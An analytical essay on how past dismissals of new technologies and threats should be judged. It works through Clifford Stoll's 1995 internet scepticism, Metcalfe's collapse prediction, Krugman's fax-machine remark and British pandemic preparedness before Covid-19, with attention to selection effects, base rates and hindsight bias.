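# Dismissing New Technologies and Threats: What Past Errors Teach About Complacency

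## What counts as a mistaken dismissal

In February 1995 *Newsweek* ran an article about the internet by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades. He wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper", that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and that no computer network would change how government works. Elon University keeps the sentence in a database of old predictions. The 1995 Blog, in *‘The Internet? Bah!’* (2015), called the article "something of an online cult classic". People who think that others are underrating a new technology or a danger still cite it, as they cite the state of pandemic planning before 2020. Both examples now appear in arguments about advanced AI as warnings against complacency.

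Whether Stoll's sentence was mistaken and whether it was complacent are separate questions that need different evidence. A dismissal is a public judgement that a technology or threat will not matter much, and events can refute it. Complacency is a failure to prepare for something when its probability and likely harm, as people then understood them, justified preparing. To prove complacency here, we would need to know who had something to prepare, what preparing would have cost, and what that person could have found out in February 1995. Stoll had no newspaper to protect, so a publisher who read him and shelved plans for a website would be a more plausible case of complacency.

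Establishing that the prediction was mistaken takes some work. "Replace" comes with no date or measure, so one reader can score the clause about newspapers as wrong once most people get their news from a screen, while another can score it as right as long as newspapers are still printed. The clause about teachers has held up well, but the one about government is open to much debate.

### Four claims inside "it's a fad"

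Someone who calls something a fad may mean that it will not work, will not spread, will not matter, or will not come soon. Each claim needs its own evidence. Stoll made versions of all four claims in 1995.

In his *Newsweek* article, which The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints, Stoll claimed that something did not work: there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet. That may have been true at the time, but it was a reason to expect no online shopping only if nobody would fix the problem, and Stoll offered no argument for that. He also told the trade paper *Computerworld*, in an interview that Elon University has on file, that managers would not connect everyone's desktop computer because clerks would spend their paid hours browsing. In this prediction, the network works but still does not spread. Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, made the same type of claim in 2007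 when he said the iPhone had no chance of gaining a significant market share.

Stoll conceded to the Canadian magazine Maclean's that the internet was not worthless, but said "it's just that there's not much there". That is a judgement about importance, and it could be true even if the network reached every house on earth. He made a separate judgement about timing when he answered "Uh, sure" to the forecast that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Amazon began selling books online within months.

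Because the claims are separate, one can be wrong while the others are right. Elhefnawy (2022), in *A Generation On*, argues that Stoll would look clearer-eyed than his contemporaries if he had claimed only that the web would not be nirvana, and that he would also have been right to say that some of the promised developments were a long way off. That is a fair defense of the more limited article Stoll might have written, but a weaker defense of his actual article, in which he scoffed at a business that was about to open.

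A forecaster can also reason well and still be wrong. In 2006 the technology columnist David Pogue wrote that Apple would "probably never" bring out a mobile phone, because the phone companies insisted on controlling every feature of a handset and Steve Jobs would never accept that. He was right about Jobs, but he did not foresee that one company, Cingular, would let Apple control the design in return for five years of exclusive sales.

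Later retellings tend to blur these distinctions. TheWrap reported that Stoll thought the internet was "never going to catch on". His article used the word "oversold", and something oversold can still become widely used.

### The cases that the famous lists leave out

Informed people either dismiss a thing or take it seriously, and afterwards it either matters or does not. That gives four combinations.

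| | It mattered | It did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed** | Buying books over the internet (Stoll, 1995) | The CD-ROM as a replacement for teachers (Stoll, 1995) |
| **Taken seriously** | A nuclear chain reaction in uranium (Szilard, 1939) | A swine flu pandemic (United States, 1976) |

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleagues to seriously consider the possibility of an atomic bomb before anyone knew whether uranium would allow one. A false alarm is a warning or promise about something that then did not happen or did not matter. In 1976, for example, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived.

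Lists of famous bad predictions consist almost entirely of dismissals of things that later mattered. The University of Notre Dame's *Bad Tech Predictions* is typical. It includes Ballmer's and Pogue's predictions about the iPhone, with occasional exceptions such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be solved within two years. It draws on four earlier lists, one of them by Pogue. Because such lists repeat the same few dozen quotations, ten of them are far from ten independent pieces of evidence.

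A list of mistaken dismissals can't show how often sceptics were wrong, because it leaves out the dismissals that were right. Suppose an editor collects thirty mistaken dismissals from one period. If sceptics in that period dismissed forty things in all, they were wrong three times out of four, and anyone hearing a dismissal today should worry. If they dismissed three thousand, they were wrong one time in a hundred, which is a very good record. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the same point when he wrote that people laughed at Columbus and at the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the clown." Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* reproduces the passage.

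Statisticians call this a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some cases reach the observer and others do not. Williams, in *Selecting on the Dependent Variable*, gives the example of people who live to a hundred and regularly take vitamins. Studying only these people cannot show whether vitamins lengthen life, because it leaves out everyone who took them and died at seventy. Scholars make this mistake too. The political scientist Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, took three well-known, highly regarded studies in her field and tested their arguments on cases she had chosen without regard to how they turned out. Her conclusions differed from the original ones in all three.

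A list of only the predicted changes that never came is just as lopsided. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), covers developments that the institute had expected but that did not happen, and deliberately leaves out surprises such as the Arab Spring and Brexit. The institute stated this choice openly, unlike most people who compile lists of bad predictions.

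### Believing in a danger and preparing for it

A conversation from early 1939, which Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, shows the difference between believing in a threat and preparing for it. Physicists had just learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If the split released more neutrons, a chain reaction, and then a bomb, might be possible. Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep the idea secret from Germany, but Enrico Fermi responded, "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said the possibility was remote. Rabi asked what remote meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

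Nobody in that room disputed the number, but they disagreed about what to do with it. By Szilard's account, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing the possibility down and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. His account may be biased, since he lost the argument over secrecy when the head of physics at Columbia University, where both men did their experiments, later decided that they should publish their findings. Fermi still tested the possibility by setting up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and found them in an afternoon with his colleague Walter Zinn. According to the US government's historians at OSTI, work by both groups in March 1939 showed that uranium gave off about two neutrons for each one it absorbed.

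That did not prove Fermi's ten per cent wrong, because things with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten. We can tell how reliable a forecaster's probabilities are only from a run of such estimates. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain.

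People can also accept a warning and do very little about it. After President Roosevelt received the letter about uranium that Szilard had drafted and Albert Einstein had signed, he created a committee, but it was poorly funded, according to the Nuclear Museum. Similarly, Wachinger and colleagues (2018) describe a "risk perception paradox" among people exposed to floods, whose awareness of the danger does not reliably lead them to take precautions. In an interview published by the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, an expert observed that even people who have lived through a disaster often rebuild in the same place. Such people already understand the danger, so correcting their beliefs would not help.

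The opposite combination is to doubt a danger but prepare for it anyway, as people do when they buy fire insurance. The American government's vaccine advisers did this in March 1976, after a new strain of flu had appeared among recruits at an army camp. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study for the US health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) found that most of these advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between two and twenty per cent. The advisers still backed a vaccine for the whole population. One of them, Russell Alexander, leaned towards making the vaccine and storing it until the disease appeared elsewhere, but the meeting never discussed what evidence should move the country from stockpiling to injecting. Preparation comes in degrees, so an argument about whether to prepare at all can distract people from the more useful question of how much to prepare.

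### Judging a decision by what people knew

By the advisers' own estimates, the most likely outcome in 1976 was that no pandemic would come, so its absence cannot show that they chose badly. Neustadt and Fineberg did criticise the programme, but for faults that were visible at the time, including a "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided".

People rarely judge a decision only by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty students descriptions of medical decisions, including everything the decision-maker had known. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated his decision at 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the odds were the same. The sample was small, but Aiyer and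 colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias.

*Hindsight bias* distorts estimates of probability. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, as when a football supporter who was unsure before a match later says he knew the result all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this experimentally in 1975. Someone reading Stoll's article today is exposed to both biases.

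The remedy is to ask what probability a sensible person could have reached beforehand. The usual starting point is a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. A couple planning an outdoor wedding use one when they look up how many past June Saturdays were wet. Fineberg told The Bulletin (2009) that major flu pandemics come about three times a century, which makes the chance roughly 3 per cent in any given year.

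The group of past cases chosen for comparison, called the *reference class*, can determine how likely an event seems. A nineteen-year-old with a spotless driving record belongs both to teenagers, who crash often, and to careful drivers, who seldom do, so her insurance premium depends on which group the insurer uses. In 1976 leading experts assumed that a pandemic follows whenever both surface proteins of the circulating flu virus change, as they had in the strain from the army camp. A pandemic was close to certain if the reference class was past changes of that kind, but unlikely if it was ordinary years. The closest match would have been earlier outbreaks that infected perhaps 500 recruits and then stopped, but none were on record.

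### What each kind of evidence can show

Documents from the time are the only way to learn what the doubters claimed and what information they had available, because memory and repetition are unreliable. Pogue reports that there is no evidence for the most quoted bad prediction, Gates's supposed remark that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody. The Hustle introduces its reprint of Stoll's article with a quoted sentence, about hardware and software topping out in the mid-1990s, that is not in the article. The documents cannot show how common mistaken dismissals were, because somebody picked them out, usually for being funny.

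To estimate how often forecasters are wrong, one needs to score many forecasts, hits and misses together. But some forecasts can't be scored, and high scores can mislead. When Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists, he found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, largely by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones. His record is weak evidence of how he would do on a question where the cautious answer is wrong.

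Experiments can isolate a cause. Baron and Hershey could hold the odds fixed and change only the outcome, which no historian can do with 1995. But their subjects were students rating paragraphs about strangers, who had nothing at stake in their ratings.

Finally, calculation helps turn an estimate of risk into a decision. Congress gave the swine flu programme $135 million. Ignoring side effects and assuming the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss, that sum was worth spending at a 20 per cent chance of a pandemic if the pandemic would have cost more than $675 million. At a 2 per cent chance, the pandemic would have had to cost more than $6.75 billion. The probability is hard to estimate, and most of the advisers in 1976 gave figures spread across a tenfold range even though they had the same laboratory results.

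## The internet in 1995 and the people who doubted it

The internet left government ownership in 1995. Elon University dates the change to the closing of the NSFNET Backbone, which had carried the internet's long-distance traffic. In the same year Netscape, which made a browser for viewing web pages, priced its first shares at $28, and they opened at $70. The World Wide Web, the system of linked pages that many people now call "the internet", was about four years old, and few Americans had used it.

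Three accomplished people publicly doubted the internet. Stoll thought it had little to offer. Bob Metcalfe, who had invented Ethernet, the standard way of wiring office computers together, thought it would break down under heavy traffic. The economist Paul Krugman, writing in 1998, thought it would have little effect on the economy.

### Stoll's article, claim by claim

The table scores the *Newsweek* article against what has happened in the three decades since. The Next Web's *Newsweek in 1995* (2010) reprints the article in full.

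| Subject | What Stoll claimed | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Point-and-click buying is an empty promise, because the network has no salespeople | Amazon and Alaska Airlines were both selling online by the end of 1995 | Failed |
| Newspapers | No online database will replace the daily paper, and people will not buy papers over the internet | Readers buy newspapers online, though printed ones survive | Mostly failed |
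| E-books | Reading on a screen is a chore, and nobody can take a laptop to the beach | People download books and read them on light, portable devices | Failed |
| Teaching | No CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher | Schools use computers and still employ teachers | Held |
| Government | No computer network will change how government works | Paperwork and campaigning moved online, while elections and legislatures kept their basic form | Mixed |
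| Unfiltered information | The internet is a wasteland of unedited data | Search engines made facts easy to find, but judging what to trust is still hard | Mixed |
| Isolation | Networks isolate people from one another | People use the internet both to avoid meetings and to arrange them | Mixed |

Stoll's claim about shopping failed fastest. He had supported it by saying his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He argued the same way about politics, using the example of Andy Spano, who ran for county executive in Westchester, New York. Spano put every position paper on a computer bulletin board, and fewer than 30 voters logged in. Both figures may have been accurate, but they describe the network's size at one moment, and a forecast also needed to account for how quickly it was growing.

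Some of the people Stoll mocked had said that shops would become obsolete, and they were not entirely right either. In a Houston Press review of Stoll's article, Jeff Balke calls the argument about salespeople perhaps Stoll's biggest misstep, but notes that shops were still outselling the internet when Balke wrote.

Stoll correctly predicted what e-books would look like but misjudged their appeal. In his 1995 book *Silicon Snake Oil*, he guessed that an electronic book would look like a miniature laptop and that readers would download texts and page through them. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) quotes the passage, in which he also calls the electronic books he had tried "awful." He judged online searching by his own experience too, after he spent 15 minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found a child's biography, a broken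 computer game and a picture of a London monument. The search engine AltaVista opened later that year.

In both cases Stoll mistook a defect of the current product for a permanent one, although companies stood to make money by fixing it. His claims about what people want from each other, such as good teachers and live concerts, have aged better. One exception is that he doubted offices would give way to working from home, arguing that isolation makes workers less loyal. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, ‘Newsweek’ takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) reports that when *Newsweek*'s editors marked up the article in 2017, they wrote "This fully happened" beside the line about telecommuting.

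The same editors marked Stoll's complaint about the lack of human contact "true" and his claim about isolation "semi-true". His defenders rely most on his passage about online noise, in which everyone shouts and few listen. Quartz's *In 1995, this astronomer predicted the Internet's greatest failure* (2017) supports their view. Stoll was describing Usenet, a collection of discussion boards he already used, though the passage does sound like a description of social media. He therefore deserves somewhat more credit for noticing the problem than for forecasting it.

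Stoll called the internet a fad in a 1995 radio interview, not in the article. He said that within two or three years people would shrug and call it "a fad of the early 90's". MPR News' *The Internet will be a fad, claimed scientist in ’95* (2012) prints a partial transcript of the interview. This is the easiest of his predictions to check, because it has a date, and it was wrong. Yet he also told *Computerworld* that year, according to an entry held by Elon University, "I love the Internet. It's going to thrive." Selective quotation could make him look like either a scoffer or a worried enthusiast.

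When the article was circulating online again in 2010, Stoll wrote in a comment on the website Boing Boing, "Wrong? Yep." He explained that he had been trying to counter widespread commentary that the internet would solve everyone's problems, and said he now tempered his thoughts with "Might be wrong, Cliff".

### Metcalfe's prediction of a collapse

On 4 December 1995, Metcalfe wrote in his column for *InfoWorld*, a trade paper he also published, that most forecasts for 1996 assumed the internet would keep growing exponentially. He predicted instead that it would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University's record of the quote.

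He gave eleven reasons, and the best known is about capacity. The traffic that followed the O.J. Simpson verdict had already overwhelmed the network. TCP/IP, its basic rules for passing data between machines, handled overload badly. Customers paid a flat rate, so heavier use brought providers no extra money for new lines. The entry on capacity at Elon University links these points into one argument, that rising demand without rising revenue would clog the network.

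Metcalfe's mistake was different from calling the internet a fad. Stoll thought people would find little worth having online, while Metcalfe thought they would use the internet more than the network could handle. Every new subscriber was therefore evidence against Stoll but, by Metcalfe's reasoning, brought the breakdown closer. In this report's terms, Metcalfe's column was mainly a false alarm, though it also contained some ordinary doubts. One was that there would be little commerce online because digital payments cost 50 cents or more each, too much for small purchases.

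He repeated the prediction the following March. His new support, in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory* (Metcalfe, 1996), was a poll that an analyst had taken among his colleagues at International Data Corporation, a market research firm of which Metcalfe was a director. The analyst concluded that the internet would move from "intoxication" to "hangover" during the year. Better evidence came in the summer, when America Online (AOL), one of the largest services, went down for 19 hours. Lewis (1996), in *Netstorms*, counted the failure in Metcalfe's favour, but also recorded that it happened during a change of software. The failure showed that a big provider could go down, but not that traffic would overwhelm the network.

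The internet did not suffer a general collapse. In April 1997, Metcalfe kept a promise to eat his column in front of about 1,000 people at a Web conference in California. He first offered to eat a slice of a large cake decorated to look like the page. The crowd booed, according to The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015), so he tore up the column, blended it with water and ate it from a bowl.

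A few days later, Metcalfe (1997) still defended his argument in *Eating My Collapse Column*, a message to a mailing list of network operators. He said he had been wrong only about a "gigalapse", a single outage that would lose a billion user-hours. He wrote that the internet had bogged down and suffered large failures, the worst of them at AOL, which he put at 118 million user-hours. He also said providers still needed to cooperate more. "I stand by my story," he wrote, and he attributed the lack of a gigalapse to luck.

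That threshold was very high for 1996. His AOL figure, divided by 19 hours, gives about 6.2 million people, so he seems to have assumed that every subscriber lost all 19 hours. Survey figures from the time imply that about 39 million American adults went online by the autumn of 1996. If all of them had been cut off for a full day, the loss would have been about 940 million user-hours, still short of a gigalapse. Only a longer failure, or one that spread well beyond the United States, could have reached his threshold and proved him right.

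The operators who answered Metcalfe on the list objected to more than the number. Kent England, a consultant, went back to the column and found that it never defined the disaster. He added that a gigalapse would happen sooner or later simply because the internet was growing, and that Metcalfe should not then claim to have been right. Jerry Scharf proposed a stricter test, under which an event would count as a collapse of the internet only if failure in one network spread to others and caused ever larger outages, as can happen on an overloaded power grid. Big outages at single companies did not meet that test. The engineer Scott Bradner had made a related point in January, writing in *Was Bob a year too early?* (Bradner, 1997) that the internet is a collection of separate providers, and that one or more of them can have serious trouble without the whole thing collapsing.

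England also scored the column's other predictions, and the doubts about business did better than the predictions of catastrophe. He gave Metcalfe four out of ten, for disappointed investors and advertisers, slow digital money, and phone companies that were not keeping up. The mark for advertisers looks generous, since Metcalfe had said users would drift back to television and England himself thought television was drifting towards the internet. England gave Metcalfe nothing for security breaches, privacy scandals or video traffic.

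Paul Vixie, another engineer on the list, rejected the appeal to luck: "I don't think we were lucky, Bob. I think you were just wrong." He said Metcalfe did not understand how much providers already cooperated, or how demand and capacity affect each other in a large network. Operators see where the network is congested and add capacity there, but Metcalfe had argued as if capacity would stay fixed while demand rose. Vixie had his profession's reputation to defend, but his explanation fits with a joke from Tim Gibson, who managed a network operations centre. Gibson wrote that now the bet was over, his colleagues could stop working 20-hour days with "spit and duct tape" to keep the net running. If so, the danger was real enough to need a great deal of work, and the people responsible for preventing it did that work without Metcalfe's help.

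### Krugman's choice of reference class

Krugman (1998) had more evidence than either of them because he wrote *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* in June of that year, when the Web was an established business. He also used a better method, starting from a base rate, whereas Stoll reasoned from his own bad experiences online.

Krugman drew on *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. By Krugman's count, about a third had arrived, and the rest, including undersea cities and robots that clean houses, had not. None of the 25 innovations they listed as less likely had arrived either. Krugman could not think of an important technology since 1967 that was missing from the list, so the forecasts erred only by expecting too much. He thought people in 1998 who expected the internet to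 transform the economy were repeating Kahn's mistake.

Krugman weakened his argument himself by noting that the third that had come true lay "mainly in areas involving information processing". The book had correctly foreseen pocket phones and home computers that could search databases and send messages. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked back a month later at a list from the same institute and picked out similar successes, including high-speed data processing and instant electronic banking. The internet has more in common with these than with undersea cities, so the closer reference class for a forecast about it was past predictions about information technology, which had done much better than one in three.

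An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 30 of the 100 items concerned information processing, and that 22 of the 33 successes were among them. The success rate would be 73 per cent for information processing and 16 per cent for everything else. The overall rate of 33 per cent would not be close to either.

The score of one in three also depends on who is marking. An economist writing in Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* points out that the first item on Kahn's list was the use of lasers for communication, cutting, welding and much else. Lasers send signals through the fibre-optic cables that carry the internet, so he thinks Kahn deserves some credit for predicting it. That seems a stretch for an item that broad. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, later examined some of the same forecasts.

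Krugman answered the point about information processing by arguing that computers were improving rapidly, but only in a small corner of the economy. Information technology, he said, employed no more than 3 or 4 per cent of American workers. That figure omits workers who only used the technology. Three years earlier, pollsters had found that 62 per cent of employed Americans used a computer at work. He argued more convincingly that faster computers are not necessarily more useful, and that word processing had hardly improved since the late 1980s.

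Even the right base rate would have left most of the question unanswered, because Kahn and Wiener were guessing whether certain inventions would exist. The internet already existed in 1998, and people disagreed about how much it would matter. A list of inventions that failed to appear is poor evidence for settling that disagreement.

Krugman based that part of the forecast instead on a flaw in "Metcalfe's law", named after the same Metcalfe. The law starts from the number of pairs who could communicate in a network. With *n* members there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 1,000 people make 499,500. If every pair were worth something, the value of a network would grow roughly with the square of its size. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other, and predicted that the growth of the internet would "slow drastically" as this became apparent.

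He was right that most possible links between members are worthless. But if each member cares about only 20 others, a thousand members have 10,000 useful links and a million members have 10 million. The value of the network still rises in proportion to its membership, and the last person to join gets as much out of it as the first, so the objection gives people no reason to stop joining. He also left out shops and search engines, which a stranger may have many reasons to use.

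### The fax machine and American productivity

In his most quoted sentence, Krugman predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He later remembered it as part of a playful piece for *The New York Times Magazine*, written as if from the year 2098. But Snopes traced it to the 1998 article, where it appears in a list of forecasts. Krugman then said he must have tossed the article off, and that he had been trying to be provocative "and got it wrong".

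Critics usually cite share prices to refute Krugman's comparison of the internet to the fax machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted it in May 2000 because he thought Cisco, which makes network equipment, must be worth more than the world's whole fax industry. Hanson (2000), in *Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, replied that Krugman was allowing himself a little hyperbole. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner argued similarly to Bostrom in 2014, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth more than $700 billion. However, a company's market value reflects the profits that investors expect it to make, and a business can earn large profits by taking customers from others while adding little to total output.

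Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, is a better test. Krugman had forecast that its growth would drop sharply in 1998, but it did not (Econlib, 2010). Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who is sceptical about the gains from recent technology, gave figures for a longer period in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012). American output per hour grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1972 to 1996, 2.5 per cent from 1996 to 2004, and 1.3 per cent from 2004 to 2012. By 2004, output per hour was about 9 per cent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at the pre-1996 rate.

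It is harder to say how much of this gain came from the internet. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) that information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the speed-up in the second half of the decade. Their figure covers making computers as well as using them, so the internet's share must be smaller. Without a matching figure for the fax machine, nobody can check Krugman's comparison exactly. It would be true only if the internet's share of the gain was tiny or the fax machine had contributed far more than anyone noticed.

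Gordon's dates make the verdict less one-sided, because the boom that Krugman failed to foresee was over by 2005, the year he had named. During the stock market slump of 2001, he wrote in *Chip of Fools* (Krugman, 2001) that for some years the joke had been on people like him, who doubted the economic payoff from computing, but that now the optimists looked foolish. Those who had promised a permanently faster "new economy" were also wrong about productivity. Gordon concludes that the internet and computers gave the economy one short lift, much weaker than that from electricity and the car. Others reply that the statistics miss much of the benefit, since a free search that saves someone a trip to the library adds nothing to measured output. That may explain why the measured benefit is low, but it also makes the claim of a large benefit harder to test.

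### What people could know at the time

In 1995 the best public evidence on how Americans used the internet came from the Times Mirror Center, a polling organisation. Pew Research Center's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995) reports the results of its survey, for which interviewers telephoned 3,603 adults in May and June and then another 402 who already went online. The margin of error for online users was 3 percentage points.

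Subscriptions to online services rose from 5 million in the winter of 1994 to nearly 12 million by June 1995, a rate of doubling about once a year. The number of computers on the internet grew at a similar pace. Mark Lottor's Internet Domain Survey, a regular count of computers with their own internet address, found about 2.2 million in January 1994, 4.9 million in January 1995 and 9.5 million in January 1996.

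But the people going online did not seem to care much about being there. Only 32 per cent said they would miss it "a lot", against 63 per cent for home computers, 58 per cent for newspapers and 54 per cent for cable television. Among CD-ROM users, 40 per cent said they would miss their drives a lot. Of the people who went online, one in five did so every day, and only 8 per cent had bought anything online in the previous month. Only 3 per cent of Americans had ever used the Web.

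Doubters and enthusiasts could both find support in this survey, sometimes in the same number. Eighteen million homes had a computer with a modem, the device that connected it to a telephone line, but in more than 8 million of them nobody was using the modem. A doubter could conclude that these people saw no reason to use it, while the pollsters saw them as the next wave of users. Stoll had compared online discussion to citizens band radio, a 1970s craze that grew very fast and then faded, and the internet's growth alone could not rule out the same outcome.

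Attachment was low because so many users were new, a cause that was easy to overlook. If subscriptions rose from 5 million to 12 million in about 16 months, well over half of subscribers were newcomers, and newcomers tend to be lukewarm. A follow-up survey of 1,003 online users in October 1996, also from the Pew Research Center, supports this. Among people who had been online for less than six months, 24 per cent would miss it a lot, compared with 55 per cent of those with more than three years' experience. The average had barely moved in a year because the numbers of enthusiastic veterans and indifferent beginners were both growing.

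Part of that gap is a selection effect, since people who disliked being online had left and no longer counted as veterans. The pollsters reached 197 former users, a significant number of whom had stopped by choice. But some individuals had also grown more attached. The pollsters spoke again to 194 people from the first survey, and of those who had said in 1995 that they would not miss being online at all, only 21 per cent still felt that way, though this figure must rest on a small number of people. Meanwhile, the share of online users who had tried the Web rose from 21 to 73 per cent.

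The 1995 survey already contained a few hints of this. People were using e-mail regularly, and most of those who used it for personal reasons said they now communicated more with family and friends, which counts against Stoll's claim about isolation. Only one online user in five had tried the Web, but 53 per cent of those with faster modems had. Some of that difference probably arose because keen users were more likely to buy faster modems. Still, modems were improving, and anyone who thought the Web was failing because people disliked it had reason to check whether slow connections were the problem.

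Not all three doubters could have used this evidence. Stoll's article came out in February 1995, before the Times Mirror Center published its survey on 16 October, so he could have known that the network was growing quickly but not how its new users behaved. Metcalfe could have read the survey before he wrote, and he accepted the growth in any case. Krugman could have read both surveys, and by 1998 shallow use was a much weaker argument for doubt.

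Bill Gates changed his mind about the internet between Stoll's article and the survey. In May 1995 he sent Microsoft's executives a memo, "The Internet Tidal Wave", saying that he now gave the internet "the highest level of importance". He is a better test of complacency than Stoll because he had a company to protect. His memo is evidence that an informed person could reach the opposite conclusion to Stoll's from what was known that spring, but not that everyone should have. A memo urging a large company to bet on CD-ROMs might have seemed just as sensible then, and people quote Gates's memo now because he turned out to be right.

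### Whether dismissal was the common view

According to Elon University, its collection of old predictions about the internet holds more than 4,200 statements that some 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates compiled it in 2003 by searching nearly 500 publications. The collection includes supporters and opponents of a networked world, and many of the opponents expected the internet to matter a great deal. The summary of *Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005), the book that came out of the project, mentions sceptics who thought the internet threatened privacy, free speech, property and even free will.

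The doubters saw themselves as a minority. Stoll said he was writing against a tide, Metcalfe complained that almost every prediction for 1996 assumed exponential growth, and Krugman began by attacking what "everyone knows" about the speed of technological progress. Columnists like to present themselves as lonely dissenters, so these claims are not conclusive. But they fit Netscape's share price, and they suggest that most people who wrote about the internet did not dismiss it.

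The database does not provide a way to express that impression as a percentage. Its compilers began by identifying 200 "Internet personalities", who were people who took the internet seriously. An executive who thought it trivial would probably have said nothing in print. The students also logged the parts of Metcalfe's column separately, under topics such as money and security, so a simple count of entries would include him several times. The 1,000 people in the database average more than four statements each.

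Later readers also choose which predictions to repeat. New Statesman (2016) recommended the database to anyone who wanted to "have fun" with old predictions. Its examples included the hope of Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, that his daughter would one day find a rolled-up colour screen in her cereal packet. Polls are a better guide to what the public thought than any collection of published remarks. Most Americans in 1995 had never seen the Web, so they had neither embraced nor dismissed it.

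## Pandemic preparedness before 2020

Unlike Stoll, who dismissed online shopping, governments acknowledged the threat of pandemics. For more than a decade before Covid-19, British ministers told the public in print that a pandemic was the worst emergency the country was likely to face. In August 2008 they published the first national risk register, a list of the dangers the government plans for, with influenza at the top and a possible 750,000 deaths. By then the government had stockpiled enough of the antiviral drug Tamiflu to treat a quarter of the population, according to Management in Practice's *Flu “the worst threat to Britain”* (2008).

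Swine flu in 2009 was far less severe than the planners' worst case, but pandemic disease still ranked highest in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2010). The Cabinet Office's 2015 edition, *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1*, still described pandemic influenza as "the most significant civil emergency risk".

International bodies were blunter. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) warned of a fast-moving airborne pandemic that could kill up to 80 million people. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up the board to check whether countries were ready for health emergencies, and its report came out three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia. CEPI, which funds vaccine research, repeated the figure in an announcement also titled *A World at Risk*. The board's co-chairs complained of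 "a cycle of panic and neglect" in a foreword reprinted in Altinget's *World at risk of pandemics, warns global monitoring board*. They also found that governments had carried out many earlier recommendations badly or not at all. At the launch, the head of the WHO said "this is not a new message", according to the WHO's *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019).

These documents make it harder to cite 2020 as a case of experts dismissing a threat. Governments accepted that a flu pandemic was coming but left much of the preparation undone, so they were complacent without being dismissive. British planners did dismiss one possibility in a planning table, a pandemic caused by something other than flu.

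### Exercise Cygnus and the work that followed it

From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people in Britain took part in an exercise simulating the seventh week of a flu pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which up to half the population would catch the virus, between 200,000 and 400,000 more people than usual would die, and the vaccine the government had ordered had not yet arrived. Most participants worked from their usual desks by telephone and email. Ministers and officials held four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

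The organisers judged the chain of command to be sound but found fault with the plans, and concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of the plans, some of which relied on organisations that no longer existed, and in places staff relied on their memories of 2009. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could take them. Participants also discussed mass burials without any evidence of how the public would react.

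*The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report (Module 1) of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes what happened next. Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told a ministerial committee that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee agreed to consider whether people without essential jobs should stay at home, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that the plans were inadequate.

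By January 2020, a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had drafted an emergency bill and done some planning for excess deaths, but it had not revised the 2011 national flu strategy or finished planning how hospitals and care homes would cope with a surge of patients. The programme was already two years behind schedule when a lack of resources and the demands of Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, delayed it further. The ministerial committee above the board had in effect ceased to exist. In Northern Ireland, an internal email from November 2019 described the civil emergencies branch as "not fit for purpose".

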